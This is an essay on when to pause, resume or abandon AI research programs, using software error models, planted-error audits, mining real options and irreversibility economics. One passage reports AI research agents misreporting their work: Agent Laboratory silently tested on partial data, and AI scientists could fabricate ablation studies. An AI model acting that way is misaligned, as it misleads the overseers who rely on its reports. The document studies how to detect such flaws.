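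|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 0.4 | 112 |
| 0.1 | 23 days | 4 | 660 |
| 0.025 | 37 days | 16 | 1,533 |
| 0.01 | None | 40 | 2,000 |

The pause is longest, about 37 days, for mediocre reviewers with b near 0.027. Very good reviewers finish quickly, so a long pause would waste time, while very poor reviewers find so little each day that their findings aren't worth the delay. Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, which a later section covers, has a similar pattern.

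In the last row, all 40 errors are still there, and the manager resumes only because her reviewers are too slow to be worth waiting for. The formula leaves out the option of not resuming. If the whole program is worth 1,500 before subtracting these losses, a manager with b = 0.1 should pause for 23 days and then resume, for a net gain of 840. With b = 0.01, resuming at once would lose 500, so she should abandon the work or roll it back.

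Improving the review from b = 0.01 to b = 0.1 would save her 1,340 and lengthen the best pause from zero to 23 days. A company with better tools for finding errors may therefore be right to pause for longer than before. Outsiders cannot judge a pause by its length, because a five-day halt may reflect excellent review or reviewers who were finding nothing.

### When nobody knows how many errors there are

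A manager does not know a. In 1974 the statistician Norman Starr solved a version of this problem for a proofreader who is paid by the hour and has to decide when to stop looking for misprints. Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows extended it to software in 1988. They treated the total number of errors as random and let the count so far guide the decision. If testers have found k errors by day t, about k/(e^(bt) − 1) remain. Testing should stop as soon as

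(c/s)·(e^(bt) − 1)/b ≥ k

At that point the expected number of remaining errors is again c/(bs), which is 4 in the example. But the resumption date now depends on what the reviewers find. If they have found only 10 errors by day 13, the manager should resume then. If the program contains 80 errors, the pause lasts until about day 30.

*When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a statistical note with the same title as the 1988 paper, includes an example with simulated data from a program with 1,250 bugs. Each bug found early saves a fifth of a day of testing. The rule ends testing after 82 days, when testers have found 989 bugs, and estimates that 260.9 remain, close to the true number of 261. This match is not evidence that the estimate would be accurate for real software, because the simulated bugs followed the model's own assumptions. If each bug found early saved a whole day, the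 rule would end testing after about 160 days, with about 50 bugs left.

### How the models fared with real software

Goel and Okumoto applied their model to actual failure data, and it became the starting point for many others. But its curve is steepest on the first day, which does not suit every project. Testers may find errors slowly at first, for instance, while they learn a system. Later researchers replaced the exponential curve with logistic, gamma, log-normal and Weibull curves, among others. Each describes a pattern common in testing, but none works for all projects.

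Even with the right curve, early data are a poor guide to how long to continue. Suppose reviewers find about 4 errors a day at the start. There may be 40 errors with b = 0.1, or 400 with b = 0.01. After five days the expected totals are 16 and 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the best pause is 23 days in the first case and 230 in the second. By day 10 the totals are 25 and 38, and the manager can begin to tell the two cases apart. The 1988 rule assumes that b is known, and Dalal and Mallows (1990) extended the rule to cases where b is unknown.

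Developers tend to change software while others are testing it. Dalal and McIntosh (1994), in *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, called the assumption of frozen code "usually unwarranted" and developed a framework for systems that change during testing. The simpler frozen-code model fits a full pause better than it fits ordinary development, since no new work arrives during a pause. Repairs still change the program, however, and the 2016 note points out that fixing one bug often creates others. It suggests the Hawkes process as a more realistic model, the same kind that Yan and colleagues fitted to the errors of coding agents.

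### Errors that look right to every reviewer

A more serious problem than the difficulty of estimating b is that the model gives every error the same b, which implies that reviewers would find them all given enough time. But some errors look right to everyone who reads the work, so their b is close to zero.

Suppose that 30 of the 40 errors have b = 0.1 and reviewers cannot see the other 10. The reviewers' findings then look exactly like those from a program with 30 errors, so no analysis of them could reveal the other 10. The manager resumes after 20 days, believing that about 4 errors remain, when the true number is about 14.

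Automated research already produces errors of this kind. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, ran two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. In one run, the system Agent Laboratory tested its method on only part of the data it had been given and did not mention this in its paper. A reviewer with only the paper could read it for a month without discovering the omission. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) similarly notes that a current AI reviewer that saw only the text would have no way of noticing if a system had invented all its ablation studies (experiments that remove one component at a time).

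A review that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 30% chance that the work contains a serious error, and reviewers with b = 0.1 find nothing in 23 days. If they could have found any such error at that rate, her belief should fall to 4%. If they cannot detect half of such errors, it should fall only to 19%, and it would stay above about 18% however long the pause. In the first worked example, a manager who can learn nothing more from her reviewers should abandon the work if her belief is above 14.3%. When half of the errors are undetectable, her belief stays above that threshold, so she should abandon the work even though the review found nothing.

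### Estimating b with planted errors

The manager can estimate what share of errors her reviewers find by having someone plant errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Software engineers call this error seeding. Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, in nine days. Then e^(−9b) is 0.4 and b is about 0.1. If they found 18 genuine errors in the same time, the work probably contained about 18/0.6 = 30, of which 12 remain. The best total pause is then 20 days.

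Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Finding 12 of them is consistent with a true rate from 36% to 81%, which puts b between 0.05 and 0.18 and the best pause between 37 and 13 days. Planting more would narrow the range but take up more of the reviewers' time. Somebody must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove them afterwards, or the test will add hidden errors to the program.

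Luo and colleagues ran a test of this kind on AI-produced research. They collected 200 projects for each of four flaws, such as letting test data into training or reporting only the most favourable results. Half of each set contained the flaw, which the team planted where natural examples were scarce. A Gemini model then looked for the flaws, given either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

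In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied naturally occurring flaws. They manually audited 96 AI-generated projects and found that 28 had code that did not match the report or a related fault such as leaked test data. They then tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex and their own auditing system, ReAgent, on the same projects. The table shows how far a manager's belief that a project is flawed should fall from 30% if each check raises no flag. The false-alarm rates for Codex and ReAgent follow from the accuracy the team reported.

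| Check | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Belief after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, paper only | 47% | 44% | 29% |
| Gemini, paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 12% |
| Codex, report and code | 68% | 69% | 31% |
| ReAgent, report and code | 82% | 24% | 9% |

Codex flagged two thirds of the flawed projects, but it flagged sound projects just as often, so a clean report from it should not change the manager's belief about whether a project is flawed. Another auditor in the same test, adapted from the method of Luo and colleagues, caught all 28 flawed projects by flagging 94 of the 96 projects. An estimate of b from planted errors is therefore useful only with a count of false alarms on sound work.

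Seeing the logs and code helped the Gemini model far more than extra time with the paper could have. It was a relatively small model from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but no model can find information that the paper leaves out. Running the code is not enough either. In eight of the projects that Shen and colleagues studied, rerunning the experiments reproduced the reported numbers even though the code did not do what the report claimed.

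Even ReAgent's 82% may overestimate its power against all errors, because that figure is a share of only the flaws that the human auditors recognised with the help of three Claude models.

### Why more time may not help

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Running the general models three times revealed no additional errors, whereas the Goel-Okumoto model predicts that reviewers who have found 71% of the errors will find more if they keep looking. For a single AI model, the number of errors found levelled off well below 100, so a longer pause with that model as the only reviewer would have been wasted.

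Using different reviewers helped much more. All the systems together found 93 errors and missed seven. If the 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard had missed errors independently, the chance of any given error escaping all of them would have been only about 1 in 6,500. All seven missed errors were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Litvak considered estimating the true number of errors of each type by dividing the number found by the detection rate, but noted that this fails for types that no system detects, where both numbers are zero.

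The same problem affects panels of similar reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a panel of nine AI judges that made the same mistakes so often that it was worth about two independent votes. Human reviewers are not an easy fix. According to the survey, they found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in manuscripts in controlled trials, and training helped little.

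An average detection rate can also mislead a manager about where the remaining errors are. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found about 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 18% of the citation errors (false claims about cited work). If a reviewer with these rates reports 16 numerical errors and 4 citation errors, about 4 numerical errors and 18 citation errors probably remain, so most of the remaining errors are of the type it reported less often. The team's own system, which had to retrieve and read the cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors.

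The result of a planting test depends heavily on which errors the testers plant. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments with one bug in each of five Python functions. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. For bugs that could be recognised only with knowledge of the field the code served, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. A company that planted only textbook bugs would conclude that b was very high, schedule a short pause and resume with the harder errors still in place.

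A manager should therefore estimate b separately for each kind of error and plant errors that resemble the ones she fears. The most useful examples are errors that her own reviewers passed and that later came to light through a failed replication or an outside complaint. A company that keeps a record of such errors can plant similar ones before each review. If the reviewers miss most of them, the company should change the reviewers or the evidence they see before it considers a longer pause.

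## Closing, mothballing and reopening a mine

Halting a research program may carry one-off costs for stopping and restarting, in addition to the cost of each day of delay. Economists first worked out how such one-off costs affect the decision to halt by studying mines. Brennan and Schwartz (1985), in *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments*, modelled an owner who can run a mine, shut it temporarily or abandon it. She pays to maintain the mine while it is shut and pays again to reopen it. Abandoning it ends the maintenance costs but is permanent.

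The owner of a shut mine may have to keep pumping water into its waste pond so that the pond doesn't dry out and release toxic dust. A paused research program likewise needs people to preserve its models, data and records.

### Why a financial option is a fair model

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share rises above that price, the holder buys it, and otherwise she loses only what she paid for the option. The right to develop a mine works the same way, with the development cost as the fixed price. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, and the owner of a working mine holds something like a put if she can close the mine and sell the equipment. Both kinds of option let the holder take the gains and limit the losses, so bigger price swings make them more valuable.

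The comparison is especially close for a mine because investors trade the metal it produces. Suppose a tonne sells for 100 today and will sell for either 120 or 80 in a year, when the mine's owner may extract one tonne at a cost of 100. The owner's right to extract will then be worth 20 or 0. An investor can get the same payoffs by buying half a tonne today for 50, of which 38.46 is borrowed at 4%. After a year, the investor sells the metal for 60 or 40 and repays 40, leaving 20 or 0. The investor put in 11.54, so the owner's right must also be worth 11.54 today, however likely anyone thinks a price rise is.

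Brennan and Schwartz valued their mine by this kind of replication. In *An application of natural resource evaluation using a simulation-dynamic programming approach*, Castillo-Ramiré later used their numbers to value a copper mine by a different method, in which the owner could act only at intervals. The results were very similar.

Nobody can replicate an AI research program in this way, because no market trades claims on its results. Its manager has to use her own estimates of what the work is worth. *When are real options exercised?* (Moel and Tufano, 1999) reports that models based on the decision-maker's own attitude to risk agree with Brennan and Schwartz's about which changes make an owner more likely to close or reopen a mine. The general lessons therefore apply to research, but any threshold the manager calculates is only as accurate as her estimates.

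### When to invest and when to abandon

Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out the basic investment threshold in 1986, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, made it widely known. Let V be the present value of a project and I the unrecoverable cost of starting it. An owner who invests gives up the right to wait and see whether V rises or falls, so V should exceed I by at least the value of that right. The simple rule of investing whenever V exceeds I leaves that value out.

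The threshold depends on the interest rate r, the volatility σ (roughly, the size of a typical yearly change in V) and the payout rate δ, which is the yearly income the owner misses by waiting, as a share of V. The payout rate plays the part of the cost of delay. The owner first solves

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

This equation has a positive solution, β₁, and a negative one, β₂. She should invest when V reaches β₁/(β₁ − 1) times I. An owner who can sell the project for a salvage value S should do so when V falls to β₂/(β₂ − 1) times S.

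If r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, the equation reduces to β² − β − 2 = 0, so β₁ is 2 and β₂ is −1. The owner should invest only when the project is worth at least twice its cost, and abandon it only when it is worth no more than half its salvage value.

If the cost and the salvage value are both 100, the right to invest is worth V²/400 to an owner who waits, and a working project with the right to abandon it is worth V + 2,500/V.

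| Project value V | Invest now | Wait to invest | Abandon now | Keep going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −50 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | −40 | 9 | 100 | 102 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 150 | 50 | 56 | 100 | 167 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 213 |

At V = 150, investing immediately would make a profit of 50, but waiting is worth slightly more. At V = 60, the owner could get 100 for something worth only 60, but she should still keep it because its value may recover and the offer of 100 remains open.

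Option value therefore favours whichever act keeps more choices open. It is a reason not to launch a system that nobody can withdraw, and equally a reason not to permanently abandon a program that nobody can rebuild. A pause usually avoids both. The next section covers how an irreversible launch could harm society.

More uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting, both to invest and to abandon. At a volatility of 40%, the owner should invest only when the project is worth at least 3.7 times its cost, and abandon it only when its value falls to 27% of the salvage value. A higher cost of delay weakens the case for waiting to invest. With volatility at 20%, raising the payout rate to 8% lowers the investment threshold from twice the cost to about 1.4 times.

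### The band in which nothing changes

In 1989 Dixit combined the two decisions in a single model of a firm that can start, stop and start again, paying a fixed cost each time. He found that the firm should start at a higher price than the one at which it should stop. When the price is between the two, the firm should keep doing whatever it is doing. Economists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

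Suppose a research program costs 100 a year to run and its results are worth an amount per year that fluctuates without a trend. Stopping costs 50 and restarting costs 50, and interest is 4%. A manager who expected the value to stay as it is would restart at 102, which covers the running cost plus interest on the restart cost, and would stop at 98. If the value is uncertain, the band is much wider:

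| Volatility | Cost of each switch | Stop below | Restart above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 82 | 123 |
| 20% | 50 | 74 | 139 |
| 40% | 50 | 63 | 170 |
| 20% | 25 | 79 | 130 |
| 20% | 5 | 87 | 116 |

At 20% volatility, a running program should continue even when its results are worth 80 a year and it is losing 20 a year, while a stopped program should stay stopped even when its results would be worth 120 a year. One company may therefore keep working while another stays idle, even if both agree on what the work is worth.

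The last two rows show that even small switching costs matter. When these costs are small, the width of the band is roughly proportional to their cube root, so cutting them by 90% only about halves the band. A company that wants its managers to respond promptly to bad news has to make stopping and restarting very cheap.

In the same example, with 20% volatility and a cost of 50 per switch, a manager who could never restart should stop only when the results are worth less than 49 a year, compared with 74 if she can restart. A manager who could never stop again should start only when the results are worth more than 204 a year, compared with 139 if she can stop again. The right time to pause therefore comes well before the right time to abandon, and managers who treat every halt as final will halt too late.

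### What it costs to switch a research program off and on

Idle computers, like maintenance on a closed mine, add to the cost of a pause every day. The company can reduce this cost by using the machines for other work, as OpenAI did when it kept smaller training runs going in August 2026. In Brennan and Schwartz's model, owners with high maintenance costs keep open mines running longer and reopen closed ones sooner. A company with expensive idle computers would face similar pressure to delay a pause or end it early, even though the expense is not evidence that the work is safe.

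Moving staff is closer to a one-off cost. If a team disperses to other projects, the company has to reassemble it, and its members have to relearn what they were doing. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers during its halt, and it will have borne some of this cost again when they went back. AI agents can stop and restart much more easily, if the company has saved their instructions and records.

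Repeating validation is probably the largest cost of restarting. The manager may have to test repaired code, review results again and show that the new safeguards work. These tests can also find errors, so counting only their cost would undervalue a pause. A company can reduce the cost by preparing the tests before it needs them, and a lower restart cost makes it worthwhile to stop earlier.

In Dixit's model, the price of gold changes whether or not the mine is open, and the owner can read it in the newspaper. A research program is different because pausing it does not reveal a hidden error. If nobody reviews the work during the pause, the manager learns little by waiting, so uncertainty gives her little reason to wait.

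The band does apply to a manager's belief that the work contains an error. If stopping and restarting are costly, she should halt when she thinks an error is fairly likely and restart only when she thinks it is much less likely. A review that only brings her suspicion back down to the level at which she stopped doesn't justify a restart.

Dixit also assumed that values change gradually. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that AI research moves in jumps, such as the collapse in British funding after the critical Lighthill report of 1973 and the advances in deep learning in 2006. In their model, a firm pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI not limited to narrow tasks, repeatedly chooses whether to launch what it has, continue the research or give up. How long it should continue depends on the size and frequency of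 the jumps, and they concluded that the effort may be too long and expensive for most private firms. Jumps also mean that a manager who plans to halt when the value falls to 74 cannot count on stopping there, because the value may drop from 100 straight to 20.

The threshold for stopping research may be higher than Dixit's. Weeds (1999), in *Reverse Hysteresis*, showed that a firm whose research has unpredictable outcomes should sometimes abandon the work even while expected profits are still positive. A plausible reason is that each further month of research is an irreversible expense that the firm could postpone, so the high hurdle for new investment also applies to continuing.

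### How gold mines responded to prices

Moel and Tufano tested the theory on 285 developed gold mines in North America between 1988 and 1997. Of these, 213 closed at least once, and 26 of those later reopened. The owners of 86 mines said they closed because of low gold prices. The others mostly cited exhausted reserves or gave no reason.

The price of gold fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, and the share of usable mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. Few mines reopened when the price recovered over the next two years. When the price fell again in 1996 and 1997, more mines closed, and the closed share reached about 20%. We would expect these slow closures and even slower reopenings from Dixit's band.

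To separate the causes, Moel and Tufano estimated the chance that a mine would be open in a given year, allowing for lasting differences between mines. The table shows how that chance changed when they raised one factor and held the rest at their averages.

| Change | Mine open the year before | Mine shut the year before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 16.0% |
| Gold price $10 higher | 92.8% | 18.3% |
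| Variable costs one standard deviation higher | 84.1% | 8.5% |
| Fixed costs one standard deviation higher | 97.5% | 34.0% |

Whether a mine was open depended far more on whether it had been open the year before than on the gold price. Mines with high fixed costs, a proxy for the cost of maintaining a shut mine, were more likely to be open, as the theory predicts. Larger reserves also made a mine much more likely to stay open or reopen.

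A one-standard-deviation increase in volatility raised the chance that an open mine would stay open from 91.5% to 94.0%. The effect is small, but it is evidence that owners did more than compare this year's price with this year's costs, since volatility would not matter under that rule.

Moel and Tufano's results barely changed when they removed 46 mines that had produced nothing for at least two years in a row. This check matters because the same pattern could appear without any band if many of the shut mines had really been abandoned. Owners had a reason to disguise abandonment, because in the United States calling a mine abandoned apparently triggers a duty to clean up the site. Brennan and Schwartz left the clean-up out of their model, as Aghakazemjourabbaf and Insley (2018) point out. A company may likewise prefer to call a research halt a pause if abandoning the program would oblige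 it to withdraw published results.

The evidence on restarting is weaker than the evidence on stopping. Only 10 mines reopened with higher prices as the stated reason, and in most versions of the analysis the gold price had no detectable effect on whether a shut mine reopened. The measures of closing and reopening costs did not predict behaviour either, probably because they were crude.

Owners also departed from the theory by treating their mines as a group. In Brennan and Schwartz's model, the owner judges each mine on its own prospects, but in practice a firm was more likely to keep a mine open if its other mines had low costs. In one version of the analysis, an open mine had a 65% chance of staying open if its owner had several mines and a 37% chance if it was the owner's only one. These effects weakened when Moel and Tufano allowed for lasting differences between firms. They suspected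 that firms were using profitable mines to subsidise weak ones. Shared facilities did not seem to explain the effects, because a firm's distant mines mattered as much as those in the same state. The number of owners and the distance to headquarters made no measurable difference.

An AI company with a profitable product could support a doubtful research program in the same way. The losses would be easy to overlook in the company's total results, and nobody would have to defend the program on its own merits.

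Using detailed data on investment projects, Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020) found in *Real Option Exercise* that a firm was much more likely to exercise an option when its peers had done so, and that peers' decisions explained as much as standard factors such as volatility. Firms may partly be learning, sensibly, from what their peers know. But if AI companies behave similarly, several halts in one summer are not independent judgements that the risk was high.

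### Options that nobody exercises

The mine model works because an owner can see when to stop, and stops. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argued that in business projects often neither is true. They argued that spreading out payments gives no flexibility by itself, though many managers call any small first investment a real option because they can decide later whether to spend more. The flexibility comes from being able to stop paying, so a firm that will not abandon a failing project does not have the option it thinks it has.

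Adner and Levinthal gave several reasons why firms fail to stop research projects. Unlike a financial option, a research project has no expiry date or market price, and its prospects depend partly on what the firm does. Nobody can prove that it has failed, because more time, another approach or a different market might still bring success. Executives who compare many projects may want to close one while the people working on it see a promising new direction. They also asked whether a drug company that began a project on Monday makes a conscious choice on Tuesday to continue it.

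In the table of thresholds, a project worth 100 and the right to sell it for 100 are together worth 125 to an owner who sells at the best threshold, and 100 to an owner who never sells. An owner who waits until the value has fallen to 25, half the best threshold, still has a position worth 119. Managers can therefore set a rough stopping rule and lose little, as long as they follow it and can see the value falling. Delay would lose more if the salvage value fell too, as it would if errors were spreading into the checkpoints.

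Automated research seems to me more exposed to Adner and Levinthal's objection than the projects they had in mind. Agents can propose another fix or a new direction with almost no effort, so there will always be an unexplored reason to continue. OpenAI's halts in 2026 and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra show that a company can exercise the right to stop. But in each case an incident or a test result had exposed the problem, and a program that is only disappointing may never have such an event.

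Adner and Levinthal suggested that before a project begins, firms set its goals, its deadlines and who has the authority to stop it. They stressed that strict criteria make a firm throw away useful discoveries that do not fit the original plan. Looser criteria let projects drift, so they thought firms would have to accept some of one problem to reduce the other.

Several scholars published replies. In their rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal complained that the replies treated abandonment as a simple implementation problem that a firm could solve by managing its projects better. If the critics were right, better stopping rules would be enough. I think Adner and Levinthal had the stronger case where research keeps opening up new possibilities, because no rule written in advance can list them all. Hidden errors pose less difficulty, since a manager can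 specify in advance which kinds of fault justify a halt without knowing what the research will discover.

McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, analysed a large sample of drug companies' patents and found that the companies' research investments were consistent with options reasoning. This does not settle the argument, because the study concerned why firms take out new options, while Adner and Levinthal doubted that firms would close the ones they had.

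### Learning from a small run

The holder of an ordinary option waits for information from the market. Adner and Levinthal contrasted this with "act and see", where a firm learns mainly from its own actions. A manager who suspects a hidden error may be in the second position, since some faults appear only while a model is running.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company deciding whether to adopt rapidly improving AI. The company can install a full system now, wait, or run a small pilot and decide later. Installation cannot be undone, and the installed system captures only part of later improvements. The pilot brings in no income but teaches the company how to use AI, so later models become worth installing sooner.

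In Tewari's example, AI has a quality of 1 today and an expected quality of 1.8 at the next date. A company that waits without running a pilot should install it only if the quality reaches 2.5, but after a pilot 1.67 is enough. The pilot costs 0.12, and what the company learns from it is worth about 0.22.

| Share of later improvement captured | Install now | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
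| 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Install now |

Faster progress in AI can make a company wait longer before installing a full system, if the system would benefit little from that progress. More uncertainty does not change the value of installing now, but it raises the value of waiting and piloting, because the company can decline to install if the next models disappoint.

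Tewari chose these figures for illustration and did not estimate them from companies' results. He works for a firm that invests in AI and may hold investments affected by the topic. His model also assumes that the company knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot, and that the pilot builds skills without showing whether the technology is sound. Tewari acknowledges that a real pilot would do both.

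For a manager worried about hidden errors, the main benefit of keeping a small part of the program running is the evidence it provides. In the first worked example, with p at 10% and a review power of 25%, continuing was worth 3 and pausing 2.5. Suppose instead that she keeps a tenth of the program running under close observation, pauses the rest, and thereby raises review power to 50%. If the results of the small run roughly make up for the extra supervision, this partial pause is worth 4 and is the best choice.

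The small run has to be a fair sample of the full program. If the fault appears only when thousands of agents share their results, it may never appear in a run a tenth the size, and review power stays at 25%. The manager would then do better to continue or find another way to test the work.

Tewari recommends deciding beforehand what observation would turn a pilot into a full system and what would end it, because a pilot without such a rule can become a recurring expense. The manager could decide to abandon the program if the small run or the review reveals a serious fault, and to resume after a month if neither does. If neither does, she would put the probability of a serious fault at 5.3%. When a review has a 50% chance of detecting such a fault, a further pause is worthwhile only if that probability is above 6.7%.

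## Scaling up a technology that cannot be withdrawn

A company that publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot get them back, because strangers may already have copied them, and much of any harm falls on other people. A mine owner who opens too early can close again, and the money she loses is mostly her own. Economists began to analyse irreversible steps in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry in separate work, considered whether to build on wild land. A developer who waits a year can still build, but cannot restore a valley after building on it. The three economists showed that when better information is expected, doing less now is worth more than a plain sum of expected benefits suggests. This is called the irreversibility effect.

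### A two-year example

Suppose a company can release a model now or in a year, and can never recall it. Release brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, the model has a 90% chance of being safe and worth 50, and a 10% chance of allowing serious harm and being worth −200. The later years are therefore worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25 on average.

If nothing new is learned about the model's safety, releasing it now is worth 10 + 25 = 35 and releasing it in a year is worth 25. But suppose researchers will find out within the year whether the model is safe, whether or not the company releases it. If the company waits, it will release the model only if it is safe, so it can expect 0.9 × 50 = 45, which is 10 more than from releasing now.

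*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) works through the two-outcome version, in which the gain from waiting is the expected harm avoided minus the first-year benefit given up, or 20 − 10 here. The value of a safe model doesn't affect this gain, because the company collects it either way. If the first-year benefit were 30, releasing now would be worth 55 and waiting would still be worth 45, so the company should release now. Arrow and Fisher claimed that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an act, not that irreversible acts are always wrong.

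*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) applies the idea to a mountainside in Mexico where researchers had found a wild perennial relative of corn. In its partly hypothetical figures, the expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.8 billion from preserving it. A planner who ignored the chance of learning more would develop the land at once for any immediate profit, but one who allowed for that chance should do so only if the immediate profit exceeded $328 million.

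### Option value and the value of information

In the first worked example, option value and the value of information were both 6. Hanemann explained in *Information and the concept of option value* that they can differ when an act is irreversible. Option value is the amount that the prospect of learning adds to the value of waiting, while the value of information is the amount that prospect adds to the value of the best available plan, which may not be to wait.

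| First-year benefit | Release now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait and learn | Option value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 35 | 25 | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 55 | 25 | 45 | 20 | 0 |

When the choice is between full release and none, option value is always at least as large as the other measure. In the last row, research into the model's safety has no value for this decision, because the company would release the model without waiting for the results. The option value is still 20, so a company that reported only that figure would make waiting look better than it is.

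An analyst who works backwards from next year's decision, as in Bellman's equation, has already counted option value, so adding it at the end would count it twice. Fisher and Hanemann described it as a correction for the common habit of replacing uncertain quantities with their averages.

### When the effect weakens or reverses

Sometimes inaction is the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann's *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (1986) considers a lake that is filling with pollution. If the authorities wait too long, another species may replace the trout, which then never return even when the water is clean again. Authorities who control the pollution now can allow it again later if it proves harmless, so the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for acting at once. In general, the case for each option depends on how much of the coming information a decision-maker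 could still use after choosing it.

In climate policy, both acting and waiting can be irreversible. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, lists sunk investments alongside global warming itself, since a government that has replaced its power stations cannot recover the money if warming turns out to be mild. Suppose prevention costs 15 and removes a 10% chance of losing 200. Paying now is better than never paying, because 15 is less than the expected loss of 20. But if a year's wait would show whether the danger is real, and prevention would still work then, the expected cost of waiting is only 1.5. If part of the damage becomes unavoidable during the wait, the advantage of waiting shrinks, and it disappears once that part exceeds about two thirds. The same reasoning applies to expensive safeguards against an AI danger that may turn out not to exist.

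The 1974 result also relies on all-or-nothing choices or on benefits proportional to scale. In 1980 Larry Epstein found a sufficient condition for the effect to hold more generally. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* applies this condition more widely and adds that the effect holds whenever information is worth more to someone who has kept more flexibility. The effect fails if people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. A plausible reason is that the prospect of information makes the future look better, and such people want to enjoy some of that improvement now.

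Each expansion may also have a fixed cost. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, found that the best initial scale can then be larger than, smaller than or the same as the one a short-sighted planner would choose. A company that has to repeat an expensive safety evaluation each time it expands a release may do better with a few large steps than with many small ones.

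### Adopting gradually while nothing goes wrong

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be a kind that will eventually cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

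Let μ be the probability that a disaster will come, given that none has happened yet, and λ the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology would cause one. As long as nothing happens, μ falls at the rate

λμ(1 − μ)

In their example, μ starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. A dangerous technology would take 20 years on average to cause its disaster, so λ is 5%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. The old technology grows at 2% a year. Their formula gives these figures for two growth rates of the new one:

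| Years without disaster | Belief that one will come | Sectors using it, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption speeds up as confidence in the technology's safety grows. The expected harm of converting a sector is roughly the estimated probability that the technology is harmful times the damage it would do there, so when that probability halves, sectors with about twice the potential damage become worth converting. The probability falls by less each year, but each fall makes more of the economy worth converting.

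The last two columns show that a faster-improving technology eventually calls for slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Rapid growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay now hardly affects them. This applies only where the damage exceeds what the technology produces. In sectors with smaller damage, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

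Private firms that bear only part of the damage from a technology adopt it too early, and sometimes in the wrong sectors first, because the sectors where it is most dangerous to society may be the most profitable. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman analysed is to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen.

The model's weak point is how it treats learning. At the lower growth rate, no sector uses the technology for about the first 18 years, yet the perceived probability of a disaster falls from 20% to 9% in that time. This is reasonable only if the danger would become apparent without large-scale use. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed this for simplicity and argued that people can often recognise misuse before adoption is widespread. But if the harm appears only at scale, the years without a disaster are not evidence that the technology is safe.

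### Learning that comes only from use

An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann agreed with their critics that the case for some development is stronger when development itself produces the information. They thought such cases were less common than they seemed. For instance, biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without felling any trees.

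In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make the same distinction among recent models of AI regulation. Society learns by waiting in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but by doing in those of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) and Joshua Gans (2025). Gans built on Acemoglu and Lensman's model but assumed that society learns only if somebody adopts the technology.

In the two-year example, if the company learns nothing by waiting, waiting is worth 25 and releasing is worth 35, so the irreversibility of the release no longer justifies delay.

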